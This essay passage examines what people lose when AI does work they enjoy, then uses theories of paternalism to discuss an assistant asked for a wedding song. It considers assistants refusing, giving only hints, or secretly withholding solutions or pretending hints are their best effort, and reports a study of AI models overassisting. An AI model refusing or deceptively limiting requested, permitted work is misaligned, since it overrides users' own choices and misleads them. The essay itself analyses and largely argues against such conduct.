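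Some of the pessimism is about money. One respondent asked whether a university would rather pay $40,000 a year for a postdoc or give a professor $2,000 worth of AI. Such worries may partly explain the falling motivation, since few people are happy working toward a job they don't expect to get.

But the respondents' reasons for choosing mathematics suggest that they would lose more than a salary. Most cited understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, while solving problems came third. No machine can understand a theorem for someone else, so one might expect these people to welcome the new proofs, which leave plenty to understand. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of about 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and mathematicians have only begun to work out why it succeeds.

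Yet more than half said they would rather leave than only digest and explain what AI had proved. Some doubted that anyone would fund such work for long and expected AI to take it over too. One respondent, who thought people come to understand a proof by looking for it, compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound, but if you have never touched the rock in the valley, you won't know why the bridge has to be there.

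In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that supervisors often give students a problem mainly to develop their skills. An AI company that treats open problems as a benchmark may solve them but defeat the purpose of working on them, much as a reward model can score a finished song higher than an evening spent writing one.

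Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. He points out that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb, and says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI's proof. This is a good defense of mathematics as a body of knowledge, but it offers less to the student who was supposed to learn how to do research by working on the problem herself.

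Others want to change what the profession rewards. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect an "ownership culture", in which careers depend on proving things first, to give way to one that values judgment, understanding and communication. They suggest that departments hire partly based on talks and discussions. They also think society will keep paying mathematicians, because students want human teachers and because donors have given money that universities can't easily spend on anything else. Participants at an October meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard also called for new incentives and more support for people early in their careers, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). Such reforms might save jobs without preserving what the respondents enjoyed, if much of that was discovery.

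### Why some pursuits last

| Pursuit | Do rules exclude machines? | What do outsiders pay for? | Does anyone need the result? | Can people do it afresh? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes, in competition | Watching people play | No | Yes, every game is new |
| Decompilation | Only within some projects | Very little | Yes, many players want games that run on new machines | No, one finished version is enough for most purposes |
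| Mathematics | No | Results, teaching and training | Often | Partly, but only one proof can be the first |

These few cases show where the obvious explanations fall short. They can't establish why some pursuits fare differently from others when machines do them better, especially since chess players have had almost thirty years to adjust and mathematicians less than one.

Rules against machines help only if people can enforce them. Chess sites catch many cheats by comparing their moves with an engine's. Some decompilation projects also refused AI, but they couldn't stop outsiders from copying their code and using AI to finish it. In one story from the mathematicians' survey, a research group and a visitor agreed to work on a problem without AI before the group described it to him. A few days later he emailed them an AI's proof. Breaking the agreement didn't make the proof invalid, whereas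 using an engine would have disqualified him from a chess game.

An audience helps a pursuit survive, but it is neither necessary nor always enough. Professional chess still exists because spectators prefer watching people to watching programs that play far better. But almost nobody watches most of the 30 million chess games people play each day, and Lee Sedol quit Go despite having an enormous audience.

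Losing pay can end a profession without ending the activity. Power looms ended hand-weaving as a living for most weavers, but people still weave by hand for pleasure. Research mathematics would be harder to keep up as a hobby, because it takes many years of training. Like MacIntyre's other practices, it also relies on experienced people having time to pass on its standards.

What happens to a pursuit when machines do it better seems to depend most on whether people need the result. Nobody needs to know who wins a particular game of chess, so nobody gains by having machines play it instead. But someone who wants to play an old console game on a new computer doesn't care who decompiled it, and an engineer who needs a theorem doesn't care who proved it. People who enjoy decompiling games or proving theorems then have to compete with machines for the approval, money or attention of those who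 only want the result.

Whether people can start afresh may matter almost as much. Two machines can play a brilliant game of chess without making anyone else's next game less open, but a machine that proves a conjecture uses up the chance to be the first to prove it. Songs for friends are closer to chess, because the millions of songs that assistants have written for other weddings don't use up the one that the woman could write for her friend.

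### What workers want to keep

Employers and customers need the results of most paid work, so workers can rarely count on the protection that chess players enjoy. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated tasks from their own jobs, 844 in all, by how much they would want an AI to do each one for them if it could do all of it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their jobs.

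The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Among those who were at least moderately keen to hand a task over, the most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work, which 69% chose. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had an average above 3. One worker in that sector wanted help with the tedious parts of the workflow but "No content creation".

Workers were less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was modest (ρ = −0.28). Workers who feared losing their jobs were also less keen, with a similar correlation (ρ = −0.22), and the two motives are hard to separate in practice. An illustrator who says she wants to keep drawing may love drawing, need the money, or both. Still, the result fits Wheeler and colleagues' finding that people are more reluctant to delegate what makes their lives exciting or fulfilling.

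Shao and colleagues also asked how much human involvement each task should have, on a five-point scale from none to essential. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose the middle level, an equal partnership with AI. On 47.5% of tasks, they wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly chose the top level.

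The experts gave ratings that are already out of date. They placed only two occupations mostly at the top level, where AI couldn't function without continuous human involvement, and one was mathematicians. Within about eighteen months, AI was solving major open problems in mathematics. A pursuit that seems safe because machines are bad at it may not stay safe for long, and chess has lasted even though machines are extremely good at it.

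The preferences that Shao and colleagues found would be easy to satisfy if AI took over mostly drudgery, but *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may not. In the study, 202 US workers rated 171 computer-based tasks that they knew well on whether the work felt valuable, creative, free, or like pointless busywork. Tasks counted as exposed to AI if they fell in the top quarter of a patent-based index. Workers associated the exposed tasks more strongly with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones more strongly with emotional awareness, relationships and meeting people in person.

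Ranjit and colleagues then had language models predict how workers would rate 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations. The predictions agreed moderately to well with the human ratings, but they are extrapolations and may partly repeat common beliefs about which jobs are fun. "Exposed" tasks also include those that AI could merely speed up, and an architect who finishes her drawings faster might enjoy them more. Patents show what inventors hope to do, not what employers have adopted.

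Together, the two surveys give some reason for concern. Machines seem quite likely to be good at work that people enjoy and would somewhat prefer to keep. But Shao and colleagues found that workers were, if anything, slightly keener to hand over the tasks that experts thought AI could do (ρ = 0.17), so AI's abilities aren't concentrated in the tasks people want to keep. Employers will decide much of what gets automated, and neither survey asked them.

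### If nobody needed to do anything

Suits ends *The Grasshopper*, his book on games, with a utopia in which machines do everything people need. People get any object they want by wishing for it. They have no illness or poverty to overcome, and computers already hold the answers to all scientific questions. Suits concludes that the only thing left to do would be to play games.

He tests this with two restless citizens. John Striver wants to build houses, although he could have one instantly, and William Seeker wants to make discoveries, although he could look them up. Each can do so only by refusing the easy method for the sake of the activity. This makes carpentry and science games by Suits's definition, and he infers that people would spend an ideal existence playing games.

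The inference is too quick. In Suits's utopia, the woman could still go for a walk with her friend, and children could still roll down hills, without trying to overcome an obstacle. A more modest conclusion is that games could replace work and other necessary effort, which would still make them a large part of life.

The philosopher John Danaher defends something like this in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks paid work is bad for many people and hard to reform, so he welcomes its end. But he also worries that automation cuts the connection between what people do and the good things that happen in the world, leaving them passive. Games can restore some of that connection, because a player's own decisions and skill determine how the game goes. Players can spend years mastering a game and form communities around its standards. They also differ from the people in Nozick's tank, since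 they know they are playing, they really exercise their abilities, and their opponents can be real.

Danaher's defence works well against the charge that life in such a utopia would be fake, but less well against the charge that its stakes would be small. On Hurka's view, curing a disease is a greater achievement than winning an equally hard game, so people would lose something when no diseases were left to cure. That loss would be real, but it is an odd reason to object to curing patients.

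Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, thinks the problem extends beyond work to leisure, since much leisure is useful too. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he observes that people go running partly to stay fit and practise the piano partly to get better at it. If a drug could keep them fit and a machine could give them the skill directly, these activities would lose much of their point. People wouldn't need them to avoid boredom either, because with such technology they could also alter their minds so that they never got bored.

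Bostrom answers that people in a solved world could have great pleasure, rich experiences of beauty and truth, and activities they did for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial purposes, as players do, or be part of traditions and relationships that gave them purposes. The last possibility is the most relevant to the wedding song. If her friend wants a song that the woman wrote, the woman has to write it herself, however good machines are at writing songs.

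In his "Fun Theory" essays of 2008 and 2009, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what a powerful and benevolent AI should do for people. He argues that a good future consists partly of what people do, not only of what they have. An AI that solved every problem as soon as it arose would leave them little to do that mattered. In "Free to Optimize", he suggests that it might instead act more like an improved set of natural laws. It would prevent the worst disasters and follow rules people could understand, but leave them to direct their own lives.

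Yudkowsky also dislikes futures in which superior minds have the leading parts. In "Amputation of Destiny", he discusses Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where vast artificial Minds run a comfortable society and ordinary humans rarely affect anything important. In chess, engines don't enter human tournaments or become champions, so people still have the leading parts, which may help explain why engines haven't spoiled the game.

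It is hard to say which problems such an AI should leave alone. If it could cure cancer but left the disease to researchers who loved their work, patients would die to keep the researchers fulfilled. If it left only problems that didn't matter, working on them would be very close to playing Suits's games. The best candidates lie in between, such as how a village runs its festival or how two sisters end a quarrel. These outcomes matter, though less than curing an illness, and a good part of their value depends on the people involved having reached them themselves.

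### Whether such a challenge is hollow

Suits himself raised the most obvious objection to his utopia. In a vision near the end of the book, people like Striver and Seeker decide that if their lives are merely games, those lives are hardly worth living. They convince themselves that hand-built houses are better than the computers' houses and that somebody needs to solve the old scientific problems again. Eventually they outlaw the computers. In time everyone believes the work is necessary, and games again become a way to fill spare time.

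The worry is that people want their efforts to be needed, and that a challenge someone keeps going on purpose can't satisfy them unless they forget it is artificial.

One reply is that games have always been artificial in this way. Nobody has ever needed to checkmate a king, and marathon runners could always have covered the distance faster by bus. If running a marathon isn't pointless now, a faster bus won't make it pointless. Chess players have known for decades that a machine could play their moves better, and most of them don't seem bothered by it.

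This reply is convincing about chess and other pursuits that people already treated as games, but weaker as a defence of a life made up entirely of games. Most chess players also have jobs, children or sick parents, and some play chess to get away from things that matter. Their enthusiasm shows that people enjoy unnecessary challenges alongside necessary ones, but not that they would be content with only the unnecessary ones. The fact that some people retire early and happily on a good pension suggests that some would.

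The reply is weaker still for people who never thought they were playing. A mathematician who has worked on a conjecture for six years wanted to find out something nobody knew. If an AI proves it first, she can ignore the proof and carry on, like William Seeker, but she would no longer be doing what she set out to do. The survey suggests that many of her younger colleagues wouldn't stay in mathematics for that. They understand the value of games, but they chose a different activity, and it has lost one of the things they valued about it.

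It also matters who decides to preserve the challenge. A climber who ignores the cable car has chosen the challenge herself. If an AI secretly withheld a solution so that someone could have the satisfaction of finding it, that person would be more like a child whose father lets her win at draughts. Her achievement might still be real, because she did find the solution, but she would wrongly believe that the world needed her to find it, and she would probably feel foolish if she learned the truth. An AI could avoid this by telling people which problems it was leaving to them and why, but the problems would then feel more like games.

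How bad this is depends on the account of welfare. For a simple hedonist, a challenge is hollow only if it feels hollow, and keeping the secret might be the best policy. On the preference account, the harm depends on whether the person wants to be needed or just wants something hard to do. Hurka would say she still gets the value of doing something difficult and loses only the added value of a useful result. None of these accounts implies that an artificial challenge is worthless.

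The objection applies much less to the wedding song than to mathematics. The woman isn't competing to supply the world with a song, and her friend may care a good deal about who wrote this one. But that depends on trust, and a guest who assumes that assistants now write everybody's wedding songs may not believe that she wrote hers.

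## When acting for someone's good becomes paternalism

An assistant that withheld the wedding song so that the woman would write her own might improve her life, but she could fairly complain that she never asked it to. Philosophers have tried to define when helping someone becomes managing them.

### Gerald Dworkin's conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes a definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry. One person, X, acts paternalistically towards another, Y, by doing or omitting something if:

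1. it interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy,
2. X does it without Y's consent, and
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

Dworkin finds the first condition the trickiest. Threats and lies clearly interfere with people, and so does withholding information they have a right to. But suppose a father doubts that his daughter can handle money, so he leaves her share to another of his children with instructions to use it for her benefit. She had no legal claim to the money, and it is unclear whether he has interfered with her liberty. The second condition doesn't require Y to object, since she may not know what is happening. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition that also covers interference with how someone makes decisions. That definition suits assistants, which can't physically confine anyone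 but take part in many decisions.

An assistant may have no beliefs about anyone's good, so the third condition is simplest to apply to its developers. A company would meet the condition if it made its assistant give users hints instead of whole songs to help them grow. If the company did this to save on computing, users would get a worse product, but nobody would be acting paternalistically.

Paternalists differ in how much they will interfere. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would then let him cross. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew about it. Similarly, a soft paternalist might make sure the woman knows that beginners can write a passable song, but would give her the finished one if she still wanted it.

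Correcting people's means also differs from replacing their ends. In Dworkin's terms, a weak paternalist would stop someone from jumping out of a window if he expects to float, because he is wrong about a fact. Only a strong paternalist would stop him if he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. An assistant corrects the woman's means when it warns her that her chosen tune is too high for most singers, but it replaces her end if it decides she ought to want the experience of writing.

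Paternalism can also be open or hidden. Cigarette warnings are open, because smokers can see both the warning and its purpose. In one experiment, researchers hung a painting of eyes above an office coffee pot, and more people paid for their coffee, although most of those questioned hadn't noticed the painting or hadn't connected it with paying. Influence doesn't always need to be hidden to work. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default had just as much effect when researchers told people about it.

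### Insult, error and loss of control

One complaint about paternalism is that it insults people. Someone who overrides a competent adult for her own good treats her as unfit to run her own life, and followers of Kant think this is wrong even if she benefits. Developers seem to take this complaint seriously, since Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them.

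Another complaint is that paternalists are often wrong. Mill thought that outsiders rely on general assumptions about people, whereas each person knows her own circumstances. Better AI would weaken this complaint more than any other. *Liberal AI*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), describes "choice engines", AI systems that could compensate for people's biases and lack of information while leaving them free to choose.

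Brendan McCord replies in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* that Mill had a further reason for letting people choose, which is that making choices strengthens their judgment. Someone who accepts good recommendations on every important decision for ten years can still opt out, but she may have lost the ability to do so sensibly. As evidence, McCord cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students did 48% better on practice work with ChatGPT and 17% worse on a later exam without it. The study covered schoolwork, and judgment about how to live may not fade in the same way. If McCord is right, though, his argument also counts against an assistant that makes people write songs, because they would get no practice at deciding how to spend their evenings.

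A person can object to losing control even when no one has misjudged what is good for them. Mill wrote that a person's way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode", and not because it is best in itself. If the assistant guessed correctly and the woman enjoyed writing the song, she would still have lost some control over her own evening. How much that matters depends on the account of welfare. A hedonist would count the loss only if she minded it. If running one's own life is itself good for people, the paternalist has to subtract the loss from whatever good the songwriting did.

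### Five replies to one request

The table applies Dworkin's conditions to five things the assistant could do when the woman asks for a song. It assumes that the developers chose the last four for users' own good.

| Reply | Does it interfere with her? | Has she consented? | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the song | No | Yes, she asked for it | No |
| Ask first whether she would like to write it | Slightly, if she has to answer | No | Slightly |
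| Write it and mention that she could write her own | No | No | No, though some philosophers would disagree |
| Give only hints | Yes | No, unless she asked for hints | Yes |
| Refuse | Yes | No | Yes |

Writing the song can't be paternalistic, even if a few evenings with a guitar would have done her more good. A developer who wants both to avoid paternalism and to benefit people will sometimes have to choose between the two.

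Asking first is usually good service, as when a baker asks how many guests are coming. But it can be paternalistic if developers already know that most people want the finished song and have the assistant ask anyway because they think users ought to stop and reflect. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler consider employers who make staff decide whether to join a pension plan. They see a paternalistic element in this, because many employees would rather not have to choose.

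Mentioning the alternative takes nothing away from the woman, so it doesn't meet Dworkin's first condition. The philosopher George Tsai argues that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic, if the speaker doesn't trust her to see or weigh them for herself. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) accepts this conclusion but holds that such persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. If she has typed "just the song, please", a cheerful suggestion that she try writing one goes against her will, however much the developers trust her. If she has said nothing of the kind, a one-sentence suggestion is hard to object to on either view, though it might grate if repeated with every request. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it interferes with people's inquiries for the sake of what they will learn. That description seems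 to fit a tutor who insists on explaining better than an assistant that mentions songwriting once.

Giving only hints is hard paternalism, since nothing suggests that the user misunderstands her situation, and strong paternalism, since it replaces her goal. The objection that declining to help takes away nobody's liberty is true of a friend who would rather not write a song, but less true of a service that people use because it does what they ask. A librarian who has a book but brings a reader only the index, for the reader's own good, interferes with that person's reading even if there is another library nearby.

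It would be worse if the assistant pretended that hints were the best it could do. As Dworkin observes, a lie can make an option harder to take and hide this from the person. The woman might spend two evenings on rhymes before discovering that she could have had a song immediately. An open refusal is ruder but interferes with her less, because she knows at once to go elsewhere. Refusing for other people's sake, such as to keep the guests from being misled about who wrote the song, might be self-righteous but wouldn't be paternalistic.

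### Nudges and corrected preferences

An assistant could also influence the woman more gently. It might show her two buttons, with "Help me write it" placed before "Write it for me". Thaler and Sunstein call this a nudge, meaning a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people choose without removing any option or making it much more costly. In their best-known example, a cafeteria director puts the fruit before the desserts. Nudges can have large effects. In a study Thaler and Sunstein cite, initial enrolment in a pension plan rose from 49% to 86% when the employer enrolled staff automatically and let them opt out.

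Thaler and Sunstein call their approach paternalism, but Dworkin doubts that it usually is. A warning label interferes with nobody's liberty, and he thinks "benevolence" would be nearly as good a word. Thaler and Sunstein also say that they want to help people reach their own ends. In *Nudge*, they aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and they describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

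Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, objects that advocates of nudging switch between two meanings of "as judged by themselves". The broader meaning covers many nudges, but using it no longer amounts to rejecting paternalism. The narrower meaning makes it more plausible that people want to make the choices they are nudged towards, but it covers far fewer nudges.

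Sugden's deeper objection is that the corrected preferences may not exist. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) imagine a man called Joe who picks cake or fruit according to which is displayed more prominently. A cafeteria director who wants to nudge Joe towards what he really wants has to know what he would choose if he reasoned perfectly. The paper then introduces SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings but no limits on his attention, information, reasoning or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. But there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other, in which case he can choose the more prominent item, as Joe does, without making a mistake. Anyone who claims to be correcting Joe's choice is assuming that he has an inner self who is perfectly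 rational and has settled preferences.

The woman may be like Joe. If she would press whichever button came first, removing the effect of the order might not reveal an underlying wish either to write songs or not to. In that case, an assistant that told her what she would want if she thought clearly would be making it up.

This objection still allows some corrections. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity have made a mistake, because there is an independent standard to judge them by. Likewise, if the woman believes that every line of a song has to rhyme, the assistant can correct her without a theory about her inner self.

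In his reply to Sugden, Sunstein says that many nudges clearly help people by their own standards, and that surveys in many countries show that majorities favour nudges towards healthy living. Where people's own standards don't settle the matter, he suggests studying their welfare directly or finding out what informed people actively choose. Sugden has stood by his criticism. Sunstein's suggestions are sensible for a cafeteria, which needs one layout for everybody. They help less with the woman, because she may not want what most informed people choose, and people can approve of a nudge for the public without wanting it for themselves.

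Designers also have to decide what counts as an error. McCord points out that the standard for an unbiased person comes from the choice engine and not from the user. A wish to watch television after work, for example, could be a failure of self-control or a preference for rest. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), a paper on a system that infers people's motivations from what they do, acknowledges the danger of paternalism. It adds that AI systems often phrase their outputs with an authority that masks the subjective judgments behind them.

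### Does every default steer?

Thaler and Sunstein think that a cafeteria director can't avoid influencing people, because she has to put some food first. She can arrange the food to benefit her customers, arrange it at random, or try to make them as fat as possible, and hardly anyone would recommend the last two. By the same reasoning, when someone types one line about a wedding, whatever an assistant does will make songwriting more or less likely. Since the assistant can't be neutral, its developers might as well steer people towards something good.

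Defaults influence people, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, compares the claim that someone always designs people's choices with the claim that urban planning is inevitable because people live in cities. Many old cities grew gradually without a plan, and calling that growth planning would lose a useful distinction. He adds that many choices turn out about the same however they are worded. Developers bear more responsibility than the residents of an unplanned city, since they train assistants on purpose. But they can choose a default because it carries out requests accurately, and accept its side effects, without taking any view on whether people should write songs.

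The cafeteria comparison also leaves out that the woman has already made a request, while the director's customers haven't ordered yet. The argument from defaults is much stronger for choices her request doesn't cover, such as whether the assistant should offer to work in her own memories of the friend.

This supports the opposing argument that doing what people ask respects them more than guessing at their deeper wishes. If an assistant follows a user's words and the result disappoints her, she can see what she asked for and ask for something else. But if it acts on a theory about what she wants, she has to work out that theory before she can correct it.

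Taking a request for a song literally is also a guess, and it is wrong if the person hoped to write her own. Someone who wanted a song and got hints will notice immediately, but someone who half wanted to write her own may never notice what she missed. Once she has read a good chorus, she may also struggle to think of a different one.

Thaler and Sunstein suggest three ways to pick a rule when nobody can measure welfare directly. A designer can follow what most people would choose, make everyone choose, or use the default that the fewest people reject. The last method would probably favour the finished song, but their own pension figures show why it is unreliable. Initial enrolment differed by 37 percentage points between the two defaults, so over a third of employees apparently went along with whichever they got. If few people hand back a song and ask for a lesson, this may show only that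 people tend to accept the default.

Even so, the assistant should take a request literally unless it has some evidence about the particular person. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) argues that the case for compelling people is stronger when most of them make the same error, and that leaving them alone makes a great deal of sense when they differ, are adequately informed and have no relevant biases. People who ask for wedding songs differ, and nobody has shown that most of them are making a mistake.

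### May anyone promote a good life?

Someone could accept all this and still want songwriting to survive. Political philosophers have long argued about whether governments may act on such wishes. Perfectionism is the view that a state may promote good ways of living even when its citizens disagree about them. Its opponents want the state to be neutral.

Joseph Raz is the best-known modern perfectionist. His former student Steven Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that he combined perfectionism with liberalism, which people had usually associated with neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* entry presents Raz's argument that people are autonomous only if they have an adequate range of worthwhile options, and that strict neutrality would endanger many cherished parts of a culture. A government can support these without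 forcing anybody to take part, for instance by subsidising art. Wall defends a similar view.

Rawls, by contrast, thought a state should justify its actions without relying on any particular ideal of a good life, because reasonable people disagree about those ideals. He also thought that people need to believe their plans are worth carrying out, and that a government that ranks ways of life could undermine that belief. Jonathan Quong objects even to encouragement that forces nobody. He thinks a state that favours some pursuits because it considers them better presumes that some citizens can't fully form and pursue their own idea of a good life, and so fails to treat them as equals.

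Perfectionists reply that everyone makes mistakes, and that a state doesn't deny anyone's equal status by assuming so. It makes the same assumption whenever it enforces a disputed view of justice. This reply works better for some policies than for others. Subsidised violin lessons hardly insult someone who prefers darts, but a government letter advising him to take up the violin might. Wall draws a related distinction between helping people make their own decisions and encouraging them to choose valuable pursuits. The second is more likely to seem insulting.

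Applied to assistants, Raz's view supports less steering than one might expect. An assistant that teaches songwriting well to anyone who asks adds a worthwhile option, much like a subsidised class. Raz was willing to have governments discourage worthless options, but a ready-made wedding song isn't worthless, so an assistant that gives only hints when asked for one takes a worthwhile option away. Wall has also proposed a limited neutrality that perfectionists could accept, under which a state shouldn't favour one reasonable ideal over another if there is no rational basis for ranking them. This seems to apply to a life with songwriting and a life with gardening.

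By Rawls's and Quong's reasoning, much depends on why the assistant mentions songwriting. A company would be acting on a disputed ideal if it added the suggestion because it considered songwriting a better use of an evening, but not if it added the same wording because many users had asked for such offers.

### When the adviser is a company

Rawls and Quong were writing about states, which can fine and imprison people and which most citizens can't easily leave. A user can leave an AI assistant by closing the window. Churches, football clubs and cookery schools all promote their own ideas of a good life, and hardly anyone wants them to be neutral. Similarly, an assistant built by a monastery could reasonably recommend silence.

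But an AI company, unlike a football club, can advise more than a billion people a week. If 1.2 million people a week asked for a wedding song, and the company's suggestion led just 5% of them to write their own, it would change the plans of 60,000 people. Friends and relatives give bad advice too, but they disagree with each other, so their mistakes partly cancel out, while a company's mistakes push everyone in the same direction. If its staff love making things, they may well overestimate how much other people would, and that bias could affect users who have quite different ideas about rest, religion or family duty. Switching assistants helps only if the others are different, and Koralus warns that models trained on the same data may be very alike.

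A company is also closer to people than a state is. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues, against Quong, that state paternalism has an advantage over paternalism between individuals, partly because general laws don't depend on detailed information about anyone. An assistant lacks that advantage because it deals with the woman individually and may have a record of her saying she gave up the piano. The company behind it can therefore have a government's reach and a friend's knowledge of her, though it is neither elected nor her friend.

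Sunstein sees personalisation as a way to respect people's differences, since an assistant could encourage songwriting only in people suited to it. Koralus thinks personalisation would make the assistant's influence harder to challenge. When everybody sees the same warning on a fizzy drink, they can argue about it together. If every user gets a different nudge, all they have in common may be a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which he thinks would be as useless as a cookie banner.

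Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work for the largest AI developers, also worry that hidden assumptions about the good life could turn support for flourishing into paternalism. They want many centres of oversight rather than "one institutional or moral chokepoint". This would make it less likely that everyone got the same bad advice, but a user whose assistant gave her unwanted hints could still reasonably complain.

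An adviser's size therefore matters more than whether it is a state or a company. A small firm can reasonably sell an assistant that makes people write their own songs, because its customers know what they are buying and can easily go elsewhere. The more people a company serves, and the fewer real alternatives they have, the closer its defaults should come to the neutrality Rawls wanted from governments.

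## Ways an assistant can serve these goods and leave the choice to the person

An assistant can stay fairly neutral about how people should live and still notice when someone might want to do a task herself. The simplest way to find out is to ask. Researchers and companies have also tried or proposed hints, goals that users set in advance, ratings collected later, fuller records of what people value, and a test of where help should stop. Most of the evidence comes from schools, though one trial with chess players is much closer to play.

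### When to ask

A question takes one sentence, but it delays everyone who just wanted the task done. Whether it is worth asking depends on p, the chance that the person wants to do the task herself, on L, how much she loses if the assistant does it for her, and on c, what the question costs her in time and irritation. The assistant should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose L is 20 and c is 1. If one in ten people who request a wedding song would like to write it themselves, p is 0.1 and p × L is 2, which is more than c, so the assistant should ask. If only one in a hundred people wants to fill in an expense report by hand, p × L is 0.2, and the assistant should fill in the form without asking. The break-even point is p = 0.05.

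Under this rule, when ten people request a song, nine of them answer a question they didn't need. The ten questions cause a total loss of 10, but they save one person from a loss of 20.

A less disruptive option is to write the song and add a line offering to help the woman write her own. Suppose the inconvenience to her is only 0.2, but the offer recovers only half the loss because the finished chorus is already in her head. Asking first is then worth 20p − 1 on average, and adding the line is worth 10p − 0.2. Asking is better when p is above 8%, and adding the line is better when p is between 2% and 8%. When p is below 2%, as with the expense report, the assistant should do neither.

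Developers could estimate p by asking a random sample of users. If 1.2 million people a week request wedding songs, asking 1% of them would give 12,000 answers, enough to estimate the share to within about half a percentage point. The question's wording would affect the answers, but the estimate would still be better than a guess.

L is much harder to measure because the accounts of welfare differ on what the woman loses. The values in this table are invented, and p is 0.1 throughout.

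| Account | What she loses if she wanted to write the song | L | p × L | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference account | The fulfilment of that wish, less anything she preferred about the assistant's song | 20 | 2 | Yes |
| Hedonism | The pleasure of writing, less the pleasure of whatever she does instead | 3 | 0.3 | No |
| Objective list | An achievement and perhaps some play, less any goods she gets from the time she saves | 30 | 3 | Yes |

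A hedonist would choose a higher L for someone who loves writing songs and has a dull evening ahead. But anyone who sets L below 10 should conclude that the question isn't worth asking.

On an objective-list account, a woman who doesn't want to write may also be missing something, and the rule doesn't cover her. That is reasonable, because she would answer no and the question would change nothing. Still, a developer who holds such an account may be tempted to do more than ask.

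Who sets L matters a good deal. A developer who loves making things might set it at 200 for every task, and the assistant would then ask about expense reports, since 0.01 × 200 is 2. A developer who cares mainly about speed might set it at 5, and the assistant would never ask about songs. Either number would look like a technical setting, but it would express a view about how much it matters to do things oneself. Users are better placed to decide, and they can do so without a number, by telling the assistant always to ask about personal writing, for example, or never to ask about anything. For users who say nothing, developers have to assume some value of L, and they should publish it.

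Nobody has tested this rule. The nearest evidence is about how readily AI models step in when they don't know whether help is needed. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, had four models act as teachers and watch a smaller AI model, the "student", reason through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The teachers saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once. On average they interrupted 90% of the attempts, after seeing 18% of the reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded without help.

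When the model teachers were shown the whole attempt and whether the answer was right, they interrupted fewer than 3% of the successful ones. So they could leave a student alone when it was clear that she didn't need help, but when it was unclear, they nearly always stepped in. Given the same information as the models, human teachers interrupted 74% of attempts on a set of 30 brain teasers, typically about three-quarters of the way through, while the models interrupted 94%, about a quarter of the way through. Telling the models to intervene only if it was truly necessary made little difference, so an assistant may need more than a line of instructions to hold back.

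A songwriter may need plenty of help and still want to write. An assistant that assumes by default that people need rescuing is likely to misjudge both whether they need help and whether they want to do the task themselves.

### Hints and study modes

If the woman says she wants to write the song, the assistant has to help her without taking over. This kind of help, called scaffolding, includes hints and questions. The assistant has to recognize where she is stuck and offer just enough to get her moving. In the experiment by Teo and colleagues, the models tended to give too much help. On the brain teasers, about 59% of their messages gave away the full solution or something close to it, compared with 35% of the messages people wrote. People sometimes just told the student she was on the right track, which the models never did.

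*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), the high-school study that McCord cites, is the best-known trial of hints. It compared students who had no AI with students who had one of two tutors built on GPT-4. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and its users did worse in the mathematics exam than those without AI. The other used teachers' input to give hints without handing over answers. Its users did 127% better than the control group in practice sessions and about equally well in the exam, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*.

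Hints therefore prevented the harm, but students learned no more from them than from a textbook and their notes. The large improvement during practice could easily have persuaded students, or the company selling the tutor, that the students were learning much more.

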